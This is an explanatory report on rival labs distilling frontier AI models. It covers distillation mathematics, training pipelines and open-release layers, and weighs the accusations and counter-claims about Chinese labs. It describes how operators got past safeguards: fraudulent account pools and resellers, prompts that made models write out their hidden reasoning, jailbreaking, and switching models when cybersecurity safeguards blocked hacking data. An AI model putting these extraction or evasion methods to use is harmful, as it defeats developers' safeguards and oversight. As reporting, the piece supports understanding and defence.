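# Distillation of frontier AI models by rival labs: how it is detected, and whether published training stacks make the resulting models more trustworthy

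## What distillation is and what can be published about a model

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Here both are large language models, which read text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a model picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

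Most distillation is uncontroversial. AI labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about labs that distil a rival's model against the rival's wishes. American developers and security agencies have accused several Chinese labs of doing this. Some of the same labs let anyone download their models and the software used to train them, and people disagree about how much that openness is worth.

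Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google on image and speech recognition, credited Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version, and wanted to compress a slow collection of networks into one small enough to serve many users. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford applied the idea to a commercial language model. In *Alpaca* (2023), they trained a small Meta model on 52,000 answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $600 in all. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with six smaller models distilled from it. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is still one of the fullest public accounts of how a lab trains such a model.

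### Matching probabilities and copying text

In the original form of distillation, the student tries to reproduce the teacher's whole list of probabilities. A model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each possible token $i$, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Higher values flatten the distribution. If $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ the student's, both at temperature $T$, training minimises

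$$L = -\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; \lambda \log q^{*}$$

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second term is optional. In it, $q^{*}$ is the probability the student assigns to the known correct answer at temperature 1, and $\lambda$ is a weight, which Hinton and colleagues found worked best when low. The factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in proportion when the temperature changes.

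Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. With $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the numbers might look like this:

| Token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push on the student's score, from the teacher's probabilities | Push from the bare correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
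| cheese | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The loss is −(0.70 ln 0.40 + 0.25 ln 0.30 + 0.05 ln 0.30), or about 1.00. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be about 0.75. The last two columns show why the method works so well. Training on the correct answer alone pushes the student away from "Sydney" and "cheese" equally. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a sensible mistake and cheese is not. Raising the temperature to 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to roughly 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, which makes the small ones count for more.

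Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. They then repeated the distillation without any images of 3s. After they corrected the one number that sets how readily the smaller network guesses 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. So a teacher's outputs can pass on an ability that none of the training examples shows.

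A customer who sends a prompt to a commercial model through a paid interface usually receives only text, without any of these probabilities. The usual method in that case is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, define it as collecting prompts $x_i$, recording the teacher's answer $y_i$ to each, and fine-tuning the student on the pairs. The loss for one answer is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the student assigns to the teacher's tokens.

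Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that the two forms lead to the same objective, because sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. If the teacher answered the Australian question a hundred times, about 70 answers would read "Canberra", 25 "Sydney" and 5 "cheese", and the student's average loss over them would again be about 1.00. Text is a noisier source, so the distiller needs more of it.

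Distillation can still be cheap. Taori and colleagues started from 175 human-written examples, had OpenAI's model generate 52,000 instructions and answers for under $500, and spent under $100 on three hours of training. Five of them then compared the student with its teacher in a blind test, and the student won 90 rounds and lost 89. The prompts were mostly everyday requests, such as emails and social media posts, so the result is much weaker evidence of what the student could do than of how well its answers read.

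### Why reasoning traces matter most

Recent models write out a long reasoning trace before they answer, and this trace is probably the most useful thing a distiller can collect. In SFT the student learns from every token. The final answer to a competition problem may be a single number, but the trace behind it can run to tens of thousands of tokens. DeepSeek allowed an early version of R1 up to 32,768 tokens per attempt, and later 65,536. Traces also contain material that is hard to get from people. DeepSeek's researchers observed that human-written solutions often leave out checking and reconsidering, which are much of what a reasoning model has to learn.

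A developer that shows full traces therefore gives every customer good training data for a rival model, and many developers hide the trace or return only a summary. This makes distillation harder but still possible. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The resulting text may be good enough to train on even if it doesn't match the hidden trace, and Anthropic has built detectors for such requests.

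### SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

To build a reasoning model, a lab starts with a base model, which has been trained to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. The lab often applies SFT next, then reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

DeepSeek's method shows the mechanics. For each question the model makes 16 attempts. A program checks each final answer, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, say 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for that attempt is

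$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a signal of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the model shifts towards whatever the successful attempts had in common. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. RL can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes, a limitation known as the cold start problem.

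The standard remedy is SFT on solved examples before RL begins. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many models start from reasoning text that their developers took from existing models, filtered and polished. This step is a natural place for a rival's traces to enter a training run.

Developers can skip the step. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero with RL alone, and its score on AIME 2024, a set of American school competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model could already solve some of the problems, so it did not face a completely cold start. DeepSeek attributes this to the large amount of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in the base model's original training data.

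R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a cold-start stage that used thousands of examples in a more conversational style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says these examples came from R1-Zero, which would make the stage a case of a lab distilling its own model. After this stage, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7 against 46.6 on one benchmark) but did worse on the competition problems (59.0% against 77.9%). RL then raised the competition score to 74.0%, and further rounds of SFT and RL raised it to 79.8% in the finished R1.

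Small models seem to gain more from distilling a strong teacher than from their own reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) includes R1 as a case study and gives DeepSeek's comparison of two models with 32 billion weights. The model distilled from R1 solved 72.6% of the AIME problems at the first attempt, compared with 47.0% for the model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

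SFT on a teacher's text has a known weakness. The student practises only in situations that the teacher gets into, and once it makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it is on unfamiliar ground and tends to drift further off. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the attempt and having the teacher grade each token. In the version that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published, the penalty for a token is

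$$\log q(\text{token}) - \log p(\text{token})$$

where $q$ is again the student's probability and $p$ the teacher's. In the Australian example, a student that writes "cheese" gets a penalty of ln(0.30/0.05), about 1.79, and one that writes "Canberra" gets a small reward of 0.56. RL gives one verdict on a whole attempt. This method gives a verdict on every token, and the savings can be large. Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which took a small model that scored 55.0% on AIME after SFT and raised it to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of RL, or to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation.

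The method requires the teacher to return its probabilities for text that the student wrote. This is easy with a lab's own model or one with open weights (weights that anyone can download and run), but impossible through an interface that returns only text. Distillers can still use such an interface for more than collecting answers to copy. Anthropic reported prompts that used Claude to grade answers for another model's RL, and noted that distillers also collect tasks for RL.

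### What developers allow

Accusers and accused agree that distillation is legitimate in itself. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method". The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI describe it the same way in their joint advisory against Chinese firms, as reported in *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) in the trade publication ITPro. A lab may distil its own models, and anyone may distil a model whose licence permits it, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly does.

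Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the teacher's owner forbids, usually in its terms of service. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, customers own their outputs but may not use the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar ban. According to its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, customers need written permission to train AI models with its services, a rule not limited to competing models. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party summary, reports the same broad rule in the usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. The commercial terms incorporate that policy, so the broader rule probably binds business customers too.

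OpenAI also assigns ownership of outputs to the customer and forbids their use to develop competing models. The May 2025 version of its business agreement makes two exceptions. Customers may use outputs to train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they do not distribute or sell those models, and to customise OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* bar individual users from training competing models and from extracting outputs automatically.

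These are contract terms, and the usual penalty for breaking them is loss of access. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of breaking its policy. The terms fit badly when a lab picks up a rival's outputs from web pages, which it can do without opening an account. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and says it did not intentionally add such text in the final phase of that training.

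### What a lab can publish

Calling a model "open" can mean several things. A lab can publish any of the following and withhold the rest.

| Layer | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the finished model | Run the model, test it, train it further |
| Training software | The code that carries out SFT or RL across many chips | Read the method and run it on other models |
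| Data and tasks | Documents, example answers, RL problems and the programs that score them | Look for a teacher's text, attempt to repeat the run |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the model saved at different stages | See at which stage an ability or habit appeared |
| Logs | Settings, rewards and losses recorded during training | Compare a repeat run with the original |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights but may withhold everything else. Developers can also publish the training stack, such as slime, the RL framework behind the Chinese GLM models. Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, come with weights, code, training data and intermediate checkpoints.

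Actual releases combine the layers in different ways. Taori and colleagues published Alpaca's data and training recipe immediately but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper that gives the learning rate, the number of attempts per question and the scores of three intermediate checkpoints. Tang released complete scripts for repeating a much smaller experiment, described in *On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning with SkyRL*, along with its training logs.

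The data layer matters more than the software in determining whether a model was distilled without authorisation. The same SFT code can run on a lab's own examples or on a rival's traces, and the code may not show which was used.

### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

Arguments about whether openness makes a model more trustworthy often run together three separate properties.

A model can be trustworthy in the sense that its developer is honest about its provenance, meaning its base model, data, teachers and training steps. Even an honest developer can find it hard to give a complete record, because it may not know what the base model and teachers were trained on. Rawat and colleagues faced this problem when they needed teachers and students with no prior connection for their experiments. They relied mainly on pairs from different American companies, reasoning that most leading models may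 already have been distilled from one another.

The word can also refer to identity, meaning that the model is the one it is said to be. Someone who downloads weights can check that the file matches the one the developer released, but someone who pays a hosting company for access sees only text and has to trust that the company is running that model and not a cheaper one. Similarly, a published training stack may not be the software that produced the published weights.

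A safe model refuses dangerous requests, resists attempts to trick it, and contains no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger does. Developers can be honest about how they built a model without making it safe. Taori and colleagues disclosed Alpaca's teacher, its data and the OpenAI terms that restricted its use, and in the same post they wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures and that the model was not ready for general use. Their public demo had a content filter and a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as the model's own, but they expected that people could bypass both once the weights were released. DeepSeek's researchers rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and similarly warn that anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the protections away.

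## The view that Chinese labs have copied American models on a large scale

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US government say that Chinese labs have used fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train on them on an industrial scale, and that much of China's recent progress in AI depends on this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to reproduce a model's abilities without permission. The definition leaves out smaller cases of unauthorised distillation, such as a hobbyist training a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers, which probably also breaks Anthropic's rules.

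### The first accusations

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. OpenAI began raising the matter in private at about the same time, and on 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences. By Wildeford's account, OpenAI also reported that Chinese operators were trying to rebuild its whole training process as well as copy its models' answers.

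Anthropic published the first detailed numbers on 23 February, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the labs went through resellers, which send their customers' requests through large pools of accounts under false names. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

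Most of the traffic concerned coding and using software tools, which let a model work as an agent. DeepSeek's share was small but more varied. Its operators also asked Claude to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use the answers to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours, but this is weaker evidence of the campaign's purpose because an ordinary heavy user might do the same.

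Google made a similar complaint the same month, as Uren (2026) notes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Elon Musk's company xAI had joined the accusers by April, when Mahmood gave written testimony to the House committee on China.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic has since reported much larger numbers. In late June it accused Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to the security news site CyberScoop. An exchange is presumably one request and its reply. In September Anthropic published new counts for five labs. The daily averages below are those counts divided by the number of days, assuming that "between May and July" means three full months.

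| Lab | Reported in 2026 | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | not given | |
| Moonshot | February | over 3.4 million | not given | |
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | not given | |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
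| DeepSeek | September | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | September | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. The totals alone are misleading because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. However, Anthropic may have chosen DeepSeek's busiest two weeks.

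The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure covers 45 days, and the last 36 also fall within the period of the September figure. If traffic was steady over those 45 days, about 6 million of the exchanges in the June figure came before May, and the total from 22 April to the end of July would be roughly 157 million.

The number may have grown so much because Alibaba sped up around the time Anthropic accused it in public. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. This is plausible, since Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic may also have later linked more of the May and early June traffic to Alibaba. The September report does not mention the earlier figure, so an outsider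 can't tell how much each contributed to the increase.

Stanford's Alpaca project needed only 52,000 answers to train a passable chatbot, so even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek could be useful for training. The larger totals may be less useful than this comparison suggests. A coding agent may send dozens of requests during one task, so 151 million exchanges could contain far fewer complete examples. Anthropic also doesn't separate the exchanges that labs trained on from those in which, it says, Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer their own customers. But its counts cover only what it detected on its own service, and labs can get Claude's outputs elsewhere. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reselling service that offers American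 models and none of MiniMax's own. Anthropic gives no count for either lab.

### What the labs did with the outputs

Anthropic describes labs using Claude at almost every stage of building a reasoning model. Alibaba's operators had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and turned the results into SFT examples. By Anthropic's account, those examples went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Xiaomi replayed its customers' coding sessions to Claude and kept the replies for SFT and RL.

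Zhipu makes the GLM models and does business outside China as Z.ai. Over ten days in June, its operators rotated through 273 accounts to collect reasoning traces, and used 770,609 exchanges to have Claude clean up traces they had already captured. Zhipu also had Claude judge other models' answers, filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests.

Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal infrastructure for building models and to research new model designs. Such use is not distillation. An Alibaba engineer in China who asks Claude to debug a training script breaks Anthropic's regional rules, but he hasn't trained a student model on a teacher's outputs. Anthropic treats this use separately from distillation, which is probably right, but it does support the broader claim that these labs relied on American models in their daily work.

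### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI has published more about reasoning traces than about scale. It reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, that operators had got its models to reproduce reasoning that the company normally hides. They used the models' ordinary interface, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or accessing stored conversations.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw a little of the campaign's activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it shut the operation down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. These volumes are far smaller than Anthropic's, but the prompts were aimed at hidden reasoning, and operators who send only a few prompts from each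 account are harder to notice.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf and said it did not know whether the rest was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no evidence for the attribution and declined to add anything "for security reasons". Anthropic at least names the kinds of records it used to link accounts to labs. Readers have only OpenAI's word for Moonshot's role in the OpenAI campaign, although Anthropic separately accused the same lab of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning in the same month.

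OpenAI returned to the subject on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presents distillation as a matter of safety and national security. The company now bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI presents the lower rate as progress, but the higher one better supports the accusations, because it means that until recently a determined operator could get at a flagship model's hidden reasoning about half the time.

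### The US government's position

The US government has moved from a general complaint to naming companies and threatening penalties. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China in a memorandum of a deliberate campaign against American models. He wrote that operators used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), as quoted by the security association ASIS International.

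In July Kratsios accused Moonshot by name of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. The government also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American export rules bar it from having. *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists both charges under the date 22 July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that sanctions were "on the table" and that Moonshot could be added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The website Noqta (2026) dates Kimi K3's release to 16 July, 15 days after Fable's.

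The fullest official statement is the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory of 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

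What sets the advisory apart from the companies' reports is how often it ties a particular teacher to a particular student. The agencies say that:

- DeepSeek used a dozen American models to train V3 and R1, though several of the models they list came out after R1
- Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5
- MiniMax improved its M2 model with Claude and Gemini, and tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product
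- StepFun used Claude and the GPT-5 family to improve the coding of its Step 4 model
- Alibaba drew on Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 for software engineering and customer service.

Each company sees only its own traffic, so a list covering four American developers is potentially the strongest evidence for this view. However, the list doesn't always match what the companies have published. In its September report, Anthropic says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Claude Opus and doesn't mention Moonshot using Fable. It says Zhipu tried to distil Fable. The agencies may well have information that Anthropic has withheld, but the claim about Fable and Kimi K3, which prompted the threat of sanctions, is currently supported only by the government's statement.

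### Time and money

The accusers' first reason for concern is that distilling a model costs less than developing one. A developer that wants a strong reasoning model must find out which training methods work, write tasks of the right difficulty and spend heavily on RL. A distiller gets the results of that work in the teacher's answers. Anthropic says a competitor can acquire abilities this way "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". In September it added that distillation in its own research had brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the accused labs had collected. It gave no figures, but the claim is consistent with DeepSeek's finding that a model distilled from R1 easily outscored one of the same size trained by RL alone.

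The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. Many people had taken the figure as proof that a lab with few chips could catch up through clever engineering. The legal and policy site Just Security similarly concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". If DeepSeek did train on the outputs of American models, the objection is sound, because American labs paid part of the cost of its model, though how much is unknown.

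Even on this view, distillation leaves a lab somewhat behind its teacher, because the lab can't copy a model before it is available. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says distillation helps make China "an even faster follower" (CNAS, 2026). That may be bad enough for the American companies, which pay for the research and have only a short time to earn the money back before a cheaper rival appears.

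### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow the development of Chinese models. Anthropic, which supports the restrictions, argues that distillation undermines them because a lab can make up for some of its lack of computing power by copying another model's abilities. Anthropic says distillation also makes the restrictions look useless, because observers who see a strong Chinese model conclude that engineers have found a way around the chip shortage. In Anthropic's view, such models depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American ones.

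Anthropic then argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because distilling on a large scale itself takes advanced chips. This is in tension with the first point, since chip controls do less than their supporters hope if distillation is a substitute for chips. Both points can hold if distillation reduces the computing a lab needs without eliminating it. A lab still has to train a base model and run the fine-tuning, and with fewer chips it could do less of both. In that case, chip controls and limits on access to American models work better together than either does alone. The government's charges against Moonshot, which involve both distillation and forbidden chips, are consistent with this explanation.

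OpenAI has also called on Congress to legislate and to tighten export controls, 新智元 reports. The companies may have turned to governments partly because they have little to gain in court. A Chinese intellectual property specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) said that American firms chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

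### Lost safeguards

The accusers press hardest on safety. American developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run separate classifiers, programs that scan requests and block the worst. A distiller mostly collects successful examples of coding and reasoning. It has little reason to collect refusals, and it can't copy a separate classifier because the classifier isn't part of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a copied model may therefore have the original's abilities without its protections.

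Anthropic has become more definite over the year that distilled models lack the original's safeguards. In February it wrote that they were "unlikely to retain" them, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". Researchers can test how much of a teacher model's caution a student model picks up. Anthropic also says, again without figures, that a model distilled from a frontier one can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning ability carries over to almost everything.

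According to 新智元, OpenAI trained copies of one student model on two kinds of data from a teacher at the level of its Astra models. One group learned from the exact reasoning traces and the other from the summaries and final answers that customers normally see. The first group generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. O'Shei adds that the material covered coding and defensive security, and that the advantage remained after some light RL. So hidden traces do contain useful hacking-related skill that summaries leave out. The experiment measured ability and did not test whether the students had lost any safeguards.

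The most concrete case is Zhipu's. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3 the lab turned public records of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and set out to collect an American model's solutions. Its staff tried Claude Fable first, but Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to another American lab's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. At the end of September, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Even if Anthropic's account is right, it is less clear how much of that skill came from the collected answers, since Zhipu also had the exercises to train on.

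Once a lab publishes the weights of such a model, nobody can take them back, so Anthropic believes open release multiplies the danger. The accusers also worry about who uses the models inside China. CNAS writes that Chinese security agencies have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for military and surveillance work, and that a People's Liberation Army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek. The army would presumably use the best Chinese model available whether or not its developer had distilled anything. Distillation therefore adds harm only to the extent that it makes that model more capable than the one the developer would have built on its own.

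### "The core—not merely a supplement"

The agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six labs' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The labs bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They spread their requests over many providers, switched automatically when one blocked them, and checked the quality of the answers in case an American company had tampered with them. Labs do not usually put that much work into a minor project. Anthropic's reports add that the campaigns persisted, since it accused DeepSeek and Moonshot in February and found both of them collecting far more by July.

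All of this is good evidence that the labs value American models' outputs highly, but weaker evidence that those outputs are the main source of their own models' ability, as "core" implies. A lab might go to great lengths for data that gives it the last few points on a coding benchmark. Anthropic's phrase "in significant part" is easier to defend, and the difference matters for policy. Cutting off the labs' access would slow their progress if distillation supplies a significant part of it, but would stop most of it if distillation is the core. Measuring the contribution directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, and only the labs that built Qwen and Kimi have the data to do that for those models.

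## The view that the accusations are overstated

Moonshot, the Chinese government and a number of AI researchers reject the accusations on different grounds. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 is a copy of another model. Beijing says Chinese labs made their progress independently. The researchers object mainly that the accusers have shown little evidence, and that training on a model's outputs isn't "theft".

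### What the labs and Beijing have said

Moonshot gave its first detailed reply on 21 July, the day before Kratsios accused it by name. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters that K3 was not the rumoured "distilled small model" and that its gains came from a new architecture. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that K3 has 896 "experts", specialised parts of the network, and uses only 16 at a time, which saves computing. It also reports that Moonshot redesigned attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. In the usual design, a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computing for attention. Huang said that with the new design, the training cost rises only tenfold. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 overall.

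Claude's answers don't reveal the structure of the network that produced them, so a lab can't learn any of this from them. Moonshot evidently did a lot of its own engineering. But a lab can design its own architecture and still fine-tune the network on Claude's reasoning traces, and Huang's denial doesn't clearly rule that out.

Some people outside Moonshot accept much of its case. According to 李, Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, publicly conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude contributed to K3 but is nowhere near the full explanation.

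K3's results give Moonshot some further support. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). Those models included Claude Fable 5, K3's alleged teacher, and one would expect a copy to do slightly worse than the original. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because Alpaca also matched its teacher in a blind comparison, and Moonshot could have distilled Claude first and then used RL to improve on it in this one area.

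DeepSeek's main published statement is in its R1 paper, where it says that OpenAI's answers reached its base model through web pages and that it did not intentionally add any in the final phase of that model's training. This does not rule out intentional additions in earlier phases, and it concerns only the base model, whereas the agencies say DeepSeek also generated synthetic data for R1 itself. R1-Zero is better evidence for DeepSeek, because its success with RL alone shows that the company had a working alternative to copying OpenAI's reasoning. However, R1-Zero started from the same base model, and a paper about R1 can't be used to rebut what Anthropic says DeepSeek did in July 2026.

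Beijing has gone further than either lab. In July it insisted that China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reports that after the joint advisory in September, the Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry. The ministry was answering for the whole sector, including Alibaba and Z.ai, but its reply contained nothing that an outsider could test. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that later that month China threatened "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain its models. The claim of complete independence is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own account of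 its web data.

### Whether Moonshot had time to use Fable

When Kratsios made the charge about Fable, he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so the charge implied that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Xian called this "Guinness World Record stuff," as quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

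Both of Xian's dates are wrong:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all access |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 on its own services |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights |

Fable first came out 37 days before K3, and customers could use it for about 18 of those days. Noqta's figure of 15 days, like Xian's, counts from the day Fable came back after its suspension. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) covered the June release, and The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) describes the suspension, which the department imposed over export-control concerns. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) dates K3's release to 16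 July. Moonshot's blog and its launch post on X give the same date, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

Even with the correct dates, there was far too little time to build K3 from scratch. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot published one of K3's main architectural ideas in March, three months before anyone could buy access to Fable. But a lab that distills doesn't have to start from scratch. It can train its own base model over many months, then add another model's answers in the last round of fine-tuning.

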